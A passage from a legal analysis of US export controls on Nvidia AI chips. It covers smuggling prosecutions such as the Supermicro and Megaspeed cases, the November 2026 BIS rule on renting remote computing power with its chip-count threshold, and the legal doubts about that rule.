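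Prosecutors charged two other men in December 2025 over separate shipments. They accused one of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", in a New Jersey warehouse, where agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment. They accused the other, an executive at a Virginia company whose parent company is based in Beijing, of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the goods were going to China.

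The North Carolina supplier was not a defendant. Hao Global would have failed almost every check in BIS's May 2025 guidance, but the supplier made its sales before or around the time the guidance was published. The supplier also sold to a company in Texas, so its sales were not exports. To hold the supplier liable, the government would probably have to show that it knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the chips were going abroad.

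In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida indicted four people over shipments of Nvidia chips to China. One owned an Alabama electronics company that had allegedly sold the others chips for illegal export.

### Earthmade

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer, a hardware reseller near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. No court has ruled on these allegations.

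Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui bought servers, shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore and had them forwarded to China. At the time, exporting such servers to Malaysia or Singapore did not require a licence, but exporting them to China did. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge customers for carrying goods, so it is odd for them to pay a customer this much. Earthmade's bank could see these payments more easily than the server maker could.

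One order, costing about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had been sent on to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that Lui and others gave manufacturers false papers naming users in permitted countries. That allegation strengthens the case against Lui but helps the manufacturers, because a company that received convincing forgeries can argue that it did not know about the diversion.

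### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and was on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia that placed the orders. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, sent them through its facilities in Taiwan. Others then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The Southeast Asian company became one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in a single quarter, according to the indictment as reported in ServerNews'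 *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*.

The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that prosecutors allege at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Many reports less precisely describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The parts of the indictment that these reports describe give no similarly exact figure for the rest.

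An inspection by the Commerce Department should have exposed the missing servers. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers, loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, and moved them to the dummies. The warehouse's cameras recorded the brokers. An inspector who only counts boxes and checks serial numbers can miss this kind of swap, but turning the machines on would reveal it.

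Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. No other conviction has been reported in the case. He pleaded guilty as part of an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. It is not publicly known whether he will testify against Liaw.

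Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Reports conflict on when Liaw's trial starts. The German stock-market article *Super Micro Aktie* states that it started on 2 November 2026, as originally scheduled. But *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court had already postponed it to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Neither article mentions a verdict.

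Supermicro is not a defendant. It says it knew nothing of the operation, and it has ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two. Since Liaw was a director and the sales earned the company money, prosecutors could have tried to attribute his alleged crimes to it. They may lack the evidence to convince a jury, or they may not have finished. The subpoena shows that a grand jury wanted information from Supermicro, not that the company will be charged.

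Supermicro's investors are also suing the company, alleging that it concealed how much its revenue depended on illicit sales to China. If they win, the compensation will go to people who bought its shares, although the export controls were meant to protect national security.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore, which does not enforce US export controls as such, charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The servers, worth about $390 million, came from Dell and Supermicro and went to Malaysia. Under this charge, the suppliers are the victims.

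On 13 November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry announced that it had also been investigating a supplier, Supermicro, and complained that the company had given it only limited cooperation. Supermicro said it had been responsive. The inquiry concerns possible false declarations about server purchases, and Mint reports no charges against the company.

In Taiwan, investigators detained four people who worked for Supermicro. When ServerNews reported on the case in October 2026, two were still in custody and two were out on bail. Supermicro says it sold 50 servers to an authorised reseller, that someone then obtained them by deception, and that its cooperation helped the authorities recover them. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan has also indicted nine people over the smuggling of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. These prosecutions matter because a US indictment cannot do much to someone who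 stays out of reach of US authorities, as Chang has.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, bought Nvidia hardware and rented out the computing power. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg review of trade records that put Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.6 billion and found that it rented much of the equipment to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company was not generally illegal before November 2026. The criminal investigation concerns possible export control violations, mainly the suspected physical smuggling of chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

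The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement.

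BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The other six included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denies that Apex diverted restricted chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that a week before the listing, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary, accusing the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. The Treasury Secretary said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months.

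BIS can list a company without a conviction or even proof of a violation. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that a committee of officials from five departments listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they would be, or become, involved in diversion. The listing does not recover Megaspeed's existing servers, but it may gradually make them harder to maintain, because BIS will normally refuse licences to supply the seven companies, even with spare parts.

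Chris McGuire, a former export-control official at the White House, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which brings more foreign-made goods under the EAR when they are for a listed company. He reasoned that most of the chips would escape the listing because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replied that the worldwide rule for advanced chips already covers Nvidia's best products wherever they are made. That reading seems the better one for high-end chips, and it means the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips. The November rule had already required a licence for advanced chips going to local companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the listing makes a refusal much more likely.

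Nvidia had acted sooner because it needed less proof. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law-firm analysis in The Legal 500, points out that a supplier can cut off a customer with no public notice. For a company that depends on Nvidia's chips, a cutoff can be as serious as a government sanction, but without the formal procedures for challenging a sanction. Cutting off a customer also protects the supplier. If Nvidia had kept selling after BIS asked for records, it would have had a much harder time denying that it had noticed a problem.

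### What did Nvidia know?

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing its chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law, and said the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was still investigating.

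His answer fits the Earthmade and Supermicro cases, where several firms handled the servers after Nvidia sold the chips. It explains the Megaspeed case less well, because Nvidia knew about this customer and eventually refused to supply it. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after someone blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. The blocked inspections were an obvious warning sign, so investigators will want to know when they happened and what Nvidia sold afterwards.

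Huang also said he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He could not recall when he heard about the June 2025 decision to stop selling to the company. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China, and at the hearing he maintained that this had been true based on Nvidia's investigations at the time.

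What Huang remembers may decide whether he is personally at risk, but the law can also attribute employees' knowledge to Nvidia. His ignorance would therefore do little to protect the company if its compliance staff knew that a shipment was headed for China. A prosecutor would need to connect what Nvidia's staff knew to specific shipments, because they could be aware of an investigation without knowing that a particular sale was illegal. Mexico similarly needed to connect the gun manufacturers to specific illegal sales.

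KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accusing Huang of "willful blindness". Mast also said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that made chips for video games. Having such controls would have been imprudent, but the EAR do not generally require a company to have a compliance programme. They also impose no general duty to report suspicious orders, which is the duty Masters Pharmaceutical lost its registration for breaching. A poor programme can, however, increase the penalty for a violation that BIS has proved by other means.

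The committee also wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Where liability has landed

The joint statement of November 2026 counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Most defendants in the prominent cases were middlemen who bought from a manufacturer or distributor, disguised the destination and shipped the goods on. Liaw and Chang, the main exceptions, worked for the manufacturer, and prosecutors charged them as individuals.

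Smugglers are the easiest people to convict because their deception of suppliers and inspectors proves wilfulness. For the same reason, a smuggler's conviction does little to establish liability further up the supply chain. A supplier could use Hsu's false shipping papers and the documents Lui allegedly forged as evidence that it was fooled. Strict civil liability could overcome that defence, at least where the supplier made the export itself, but BIS has not announced such a case against Nvidia or Supermicro.

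It is too early to say that it never will. BIS penalised Applied more than five years after SMIC joined the Entity List, and Cadence entered its plea about a decade after it began selling to the Chinese university. The largest known server diversions date from 2024 and 2025. *Super Micro Aktie* relays a Bloomberg report that prosecutors in Manhattan are examining whether certain companies took part in smuggling Supermicro's products.

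Data centres and cloud providers have so far faced little punishment beyond losing supplies. Megaspeed has lost access to new chips but has not been charged, and Malaysia plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies. US courts generally cannot reach the Chinese buyers who paid for the chips. An Entity listing or a broker's arrest does not stop those buyers from using servers they already have.

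Manufacturers may find it harder in future to claim they did not know their chips were being diverted. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard. Congress had not yet passed the bill. Nvidia had also announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. If that software locates a server in Shanghai and Nvidia keeps supplying the customer that bought it, BIS will have much better evidence that Nvidia knew of the diversion than a distributor's forged certificate would provide.

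## Is it illegal to rent chips to a customer who may not buy them?

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has generally needed a licence from BIS before it starts giving restricted customers the use of more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other advanced chips. Renting out fewer chips is mostly still legal, and the rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States. Before the rule, export lawyers generally thought that a company in Beijing could legally use a server in Singapore over the internet. BIS maintains that some rentals had been unlawful since 2023, which several law firms dispute. A location tracker on the server would not detect this kind of use, because the server stays in Singapore.

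### Why renting escaped the rules

When a Chinese company rents chips in Singapore, it sends code and data to them and gets the results back, but the chips stay in the data centre. In January 2009, BIS considered an early form of this business and advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. It did so in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how it applies the EAR to a given set of facts. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers could use on a US server but couldn't download.

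When BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it controlled them mainly by destination, so a Chinese company could still take delivery in many other countries. From 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another listed country, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company could no longer equip its own data centre in Malaysia with these chips unless the exporter had a licence. But National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly address whether a chip in somebody else's data centre was "for" the customer who rented it.

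In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme it had published that January. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, once BIS formally withdrew the scheme, no US export control would restrict companies from renting out computing infrastructure.

In the same month, however, BIS warned in a policy statement that a supplier could need a licence to sell chips to a cloud provider if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train an AI model for a restricted customer's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who knowingly supported such training could need a licence too, even if they shipped nothing. The statement was unlikely to affect a provider that rented chips to a Chinese company building a shopping assistant, unless the provider knew of a military purpose.

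### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24 to the EAR. A firm now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives restricted customers access to a "significant volume of computing power". Formally, BIS licenses the supply of the chips, not the rental. It considers applications case by case, so it may permit a data centre to serve a Chinese customer. None of the usual licence exceptions apply. The interim final rule is already binding, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could then amend it.

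The rule covers data centres in every foreign country but not those in the United States. National Law Review explains that this is because chips installed in the United States have not been exported, and an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore does not prevent a Chinese company from renting any number of chips in Virginia.

A customer's headquarters matter more than its location. The London subsidiary of a Chinese company is restricted, while the Shanghai branch of a New York bank is not. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group more broadly, to include companies that are merely located in China or have Chinese owners. BIS's summary refers only to the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent, but a cautious data centre might ask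 about headquarters, location and ownership.

### How many chips is too many?

BIS set the threshold at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's power: the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. In H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

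12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre that gives restricted customers the use of 757 H100s is just within the limit, and one more chip takes it over. Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer of them are enough, as these figures from National Law Review show:

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
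| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Servers usually hold eight H100s each, so 758 chips would fill 95 servers. These would cost about $27 million at the price of the Earthmade servers, about $280,000 each. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power to a customer without needing a licence.

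But the threshold limits how many chips restricted customers can use at once, not for how long. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A customer running 757 H100s continuously would use as many chip-hours in about five months. V3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so a customer limited to 757 chips would struggle to keep up with the leading developers, but it could still train a useful model.

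A provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between its sites. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one facility. Suppose a company has 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, and its software lets a Chinese customer use them together. The total is about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

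Spreading the work over several unconnected providers may be more effective. A restricted customer could rent 700 H100s from each of three companies, and none would exceed the threshold or necessarily know about the others. The customer would lack fast connections between the three groups of chips, which makes it harder to train one large model but matters less for running finished models.

It is less clear how a provider should count several restricted customers at the same site. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s there, no single customer exceeds the limit, but together they have 900 chips. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", whereas WilmerHale says the count covers the access that restricted "companies" receive. The safer approach is to count all these customers' chips together.

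### Customers behind the customer

The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies when a restricted customer rents through a reseller in an unrestricted country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule also applies when an unrestricted customer renting the chips trains AI models for a restricted company, helps it train them or supplies it with models.

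Suppose a French software company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model that a Chinese car manufacturer has ordered. None of the manufacturer's employees logs in to the chips, yet the data centre is providing computing power "for" the manufacturer. The data centre would have to ask the French company about its customers to discover this.

An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be designed and used exclusively to "rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content", and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer can therefore use any number of rented chips to decide which shoes to show a shopper, but the exception no longer applies if it also uses them to write descriptions of the shoes.

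BIS reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception will be hard to enforce because chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model. The data centre may have to rely on the customer's promise about how it will use them.

### What a seller must ask and tell its buyer

A chip or server seller is liable under section 744.24 only if it has knowledge, so it might prefer not to ask who the data centre's customers are. BIS tries to rule out ignorance as a defence by expecting sellers to keep KYC records. A seller must be able to give these records to BIS, and the checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the restricted countries.

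If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead. This is stricter than BIS's general guidance on warning signs, which treats a suspicious answer as one piece of evidence among others. Under the new rule, an unanswered question can be enough to make an unlicensed sale a violation if the data centre turns out to be serving restricted customers above the threshold.

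A seller doesn't have to identify every user itself, because it can rely considerably on the data centre's checks. That keeps the task manageable for a company such as Nvidia, whose chips go to data centres with thousands of customers. But convincing forgeries would help the seller's defence, as they may help the manufacturers in the Earthmade case.

A seller that supplies chips without a licence must also notify the buyer that a licence will be necessary if the data centre later uses them to provide restricted customers with computing power above the threshold. According to Jones Day, the seller must make clear in the notice that the firm that uses or transfers the chips in this way has to apply for that licence. National Law Review adds that the seller must tell the buyer to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

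This notice costs almost nothing and resembles the EU's no-Russia clause, but a buyer who breaks the EU clause breaches a contract, while a data centre that ignores the US notice may be violating export law. The notice also makes it much harder for the data centre to claim that it had never heard of the rule, which matters if prosecutors want to show that it acted wilfully.

### Chips that are already installed

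If a data centre buys chips for local customers and takes on a Chinese tenant two years later, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change needs a licence. This is because BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale notes that US companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

A data centre also can't escape the rule just because US parts make up only a small share of a foreign-made server. The EAR often exempt such products, but Morrison Foerster explain that nobody can use this exemption if they know the chips inside are for a prohibited data centre.

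Data centres that were already providing restricted customers with computing power above the threshold before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Applying for a licence isn't enough, so a data centre that applies in January could still be waiting for an answer at the deadline.

It is uncertain what happens if the data centre misses the deadline. BIS warns that the data centre will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS might stop it from buying more chips. WilmerHale observe that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. The problem seems to be that a data centre serving the same customer with the same chips has not changed their use, so there may be no in-country transfer for BIS to license.

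### Five countries with a stricter rule

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also needed a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold doesn't apply here, so a seller needs a licence even for a single server used only by local hospitals. When deciding on an application, BIS considers how well the country controls exports and cooperates with US investigators.

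Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the seller sends BIS a monthly report. According to Greenberg Traurig, the report must name everyone involved in the transaction and their parent companies, and list the products, their TPP, the quantities and the dates. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer.

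The country rule affects renting mainly by letting BIS ask about a data centre's tenants before the chips arrive. Liability is strict, so BIS doesn't have to prove that the seller knew anything. BIS can add more countries to the list, and it may need to, since a data centre business that loses access to chips in Malaysia could move to a neighbouring country. It has also threatened consequences, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

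### The invented chain under the new rule

At the price of the Earthmade servers, the $100 million sale in the invented chain would cover about 355 servers, or 2,840 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 45 million. If the Chinese AI company's subsidiary rented 1,000 of these chips from the Singapore data centre through the reseller, that would be about a third of the data centre's capacity, but the chips' combined TPP of 15.8 million would be well over the threshold.

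The server maker needs a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia. It would also need one under section 744.24 if it knew about the subsidiary. To show that it didn't know, it has to obtain KYC information about a data centre that isn't its customer, which means asking the distributor where the servers are going. The distributor may not want to say, in case the server maker sells to the data centre directly next time.

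The distributor needs a licence for its sale to Singapore, for the same two reasons. It is better placed than the server maker to ask questions, because it deals with the data centre. If it gets no answer about the data centre's customers and ships the servers anyway, BIS will presume that it knew who they were.

The data centre may have told the truth when it said it had only local customers. If it starts supplying the subsidiary through the reseller a year later, the change of use is an in-country transfer, and the data centre needs a licence if it knows it is supplying the subsidiary. Because indirect access counts, the data centre cannot safely avoid asking whom the reseller serves, even if the reseller is headquartered in Singapore.

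The reseller's position is harder to work out, because it has never owned or held a chip. Under the rule, the owner, the data-centre operator or an "other party making the transfer" must obtain a licence. BIS might argue that the reseller made the transfer by letting the subsidiary use the chips, or that it caused or aided the data centre's violation. The second argument looks easier, because BIS wouldn't have to show that the reseller itself transferred any chips.

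The subsidiary could be liable for knowingly using chips that somebody had transferred unlawfully. If it has no assets in the United States and doesn't plan to buy anything there, BIS can do little more than put it on the Entity List. A listing would do much more harm to a data centre that hopes to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips.

The subsidiary also has access to an AI model through a second reseller. Section 744.24 doesn't control access to a model as such. But if the model's developer runs it on a large number of rented chips in, say, Japan, the data centre there could be supplying computing power to a customer that provides models to a restricted company. This is one of Greenberg Traurig's examples. If the developer runs the model in the United States, the rule doesn't apply, even though the subsidiary gets the same answers.

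### Were some rentals already unlawful?

BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". It also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. According to WilmerHale, BIS considers chips to have been "for" a restricted company if that company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre. BIS defines this as using more than half of the data centre's computing power. It says that companies that supplied chips in breach of the 2023 rule should voluntarily disclose the breach.

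This older test, as BIS now reads it, depends on the customer's share of a data centre's chips, while the new threshold depends on the number of chips. A data centre with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese company is far below the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but the Chinese company is its primary user. A data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company is over the threshold, although the company uses only 5% of the total. A supplier therefore has to consider both tests.

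BIS's interpretation of "for" is plausible, since a hotel buys beds for its guests even though the guests never own them. If a newly founded company in Malaysia buys 5,000 chips and rents all of them to one Chinese customer until they wear out, the customer gets almost everything a buyer would. A rule that forbade the purchase but allowed this arrangement would be easy to avoid.

The law firms nevertheless doubt that the 2023 rule went this far. Wiley state that US export controls did not bar such remote access before November 2026, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that they "arguably did not prevent" it. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". These firms have reason to favour a narrow reading because they advise the companies that would pay the fines, but much of the evidence from BIS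 itself also supports that reading.

BIS had told the industry in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export. If it meant to depart from that advice in 2023, it would probably have said so. Instead, it asked for comments on how it might regulate rented computing power. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against controlling what US cloud companies provided to Chinese customers, partly because the headquarters rule had already dealt with Chinese providers' own data centres abroad. CSET evidently thought that BIS had left the regulation of US cloud companies' rentals for after the 2023 rule.

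BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that companies still needed a licence for chips intended for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China, but it did not mention renting. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had.

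The 50% figure is particularly awkward for BIS. The 2023 rule did not expressly cover rented computing power, so companies could hardly have learned from it what share of a data centre a restricted customer was allowed to use. An operator whose Chinese customer used 55% of its data centre's chips in 2024 had no way of knowing that 45% would have been safe.

In Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), the Supreme Court held that courts should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. Courts should be especially reluctant to accept a new reading that takes people by surprise. BIS would probably have its best case against a data centre set up for a single Chinese customer, particularly if the customer helped choose or pay for the chips. Its case would be much weaker against an established cloud provider whose biggest customer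 happened to be Chinese. Criminal convictions for ordinary rentals look unlikely, because it is hard to prove that a company acted wilfully when the agency's published advice says the conduct is legal.

Companies still have to decide whether to disclose possible violations voluntarily. Doing so can halve the starting point for a civil fine, but the company would be reporting conduct that a court might find was legal. BIS normally has five years to bring a civil case, so a company that supplied a data centre in late 2023 could face one until late 2028.

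### A law about items, applied to a service

Even for future conduct, the rule may go further than Congress allowed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. It also lets BIS control Americans' support for certain activities, mainly those involving weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services. The Act has no similar provision for renting computers to a foreign company for commercial purposes. One could argue that Congress chose which services BIS may control and excluded the rest.

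BIS can reply that section 744.24 controls items. A server maker that ships chips to a foreign data centre is plainly exporting them, and BIS has long required licences for otherwise permitted exports when the buyer plans to use the goods in certain ways. On this argument, the rule adds a new prohibited use, defined by how much computing power a data centre provides to Chinese customers. This part of the rule seems fairly secure.

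BIS has also used conditions on hardware sales to restrict remote access. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, buyers of certain advanced chips licensed for sale to China must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A buyer that accepts such a licence knows what it has agreed to, and BIS doesn't have to claim power over cloud services in general.

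The rule is harder to justify legally when the chips are already abroad. BIS has to argue that a data centre "transfers" a chip when it gives a different customer a password. Its regulations define a change of use as an in-country transfer, but they were written for physical goods, such as a pump that a factory switches from making fertiliser to making nerve gas. A rented chip can change customers several times a day while doing much the same calculations. If each change could count as a transfer, BIS has the power to regulate the daily business of foreign data centres. The case for requiring a licence for services that began before the rule is weaker still, because those services may involve no change at all.

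WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. It points out that BIS had supported a bill to give the agency power over remote access, apparently because BIS believed it needed the legislation. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. That might explain why BIS adopted a reading of its powers that it had previously seemed to doubt.

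In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. That helps anyone who wants to challenge the rule, although judges tend to be cautious about national security. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging federal regulations, so a data centre may have to wait until BIS tries to penalise it before it can challenge the rule in court. Few companies that depend on US chips will want to take that risk. In early December 2026, the rule was about two weeks old and no court had decided whether it was valid.

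### What Congress might add

The bill that BIS supported, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR. BIS would no longer have to describe a new customer's login as a transfer of chips. The bill could also, in principle, apply to data centres in the United States, since the EAR cover items on US soil. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which customers and kinds of access needed a licence.

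Cloud providers' liability under these rules would depend on what a provider had to know. If a law covered only knowing rentals, providers could avoid liability by collecting little information, a gap that CSET identified in 2023. Strict liability would close that gap, but a small provider could then break the law by renting to a Singaporean company that had concealed its Chinese parent. The November 2026 rule takes a middle course by counting a refusal to answer questions against the seller. That rule covers chip sales, but a law on remote access could apply the same approach directly to rentals.

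The law's reach would also depend on how it defined a cloud service. If it covered only infrastructure, a Chinese company might lose its rented chips but keep its access to a finished model running on the same chips. If it covered every use of a controlled item over the internet, it could affect ordinary business software that runs on advanced hardware. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers addressed the related problem of how a US provider would know who its customers were.

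The Remote Access Security Act had not become law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it or adds its contents to another bill before then. The annual defence bill is the most obvious candidate. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the agreement to add the Chip Security Act to that bill also covers the AI OVERWATCH Act and a measure on chip-making equipment. Congressional leaders had not published the final text as of 4 December, so it was not known whether the defence bill would give BIS any power over remote access.

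*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months. Chinese companies that cannot buy these chips will have more reason to rent them abroad. If Congress tightens the limits on sales without clarifying the law on rentals, BIS will have to defend section 744.24 under the 2018 Act as it stands.

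## Does a software or cloud vendor pay when its reseller supplies a banned customer?

A vendor often does pay under US sanctions law. Unlike the EAR, sanctions cover services as well as items, so a vendor can violate them without shipping anything. In 2023 Microsoft paid about $3.3 million, mostly to the Treasury Department, after resellers had supplied its software to banned customers in Russia and elsewhere. But that was very little money for Microsoft, and most Chinese AI companies don't appear to be under sanctions of this kind.

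### What sanctions forbid

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions programmes, mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Some programmes cover places such as Iran, to which nobody may supply goods, technology or services from the United States, with limited exceptions. Others cover people and companies, whom OFAC names on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List). Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed company, and generally may not deal with the company.

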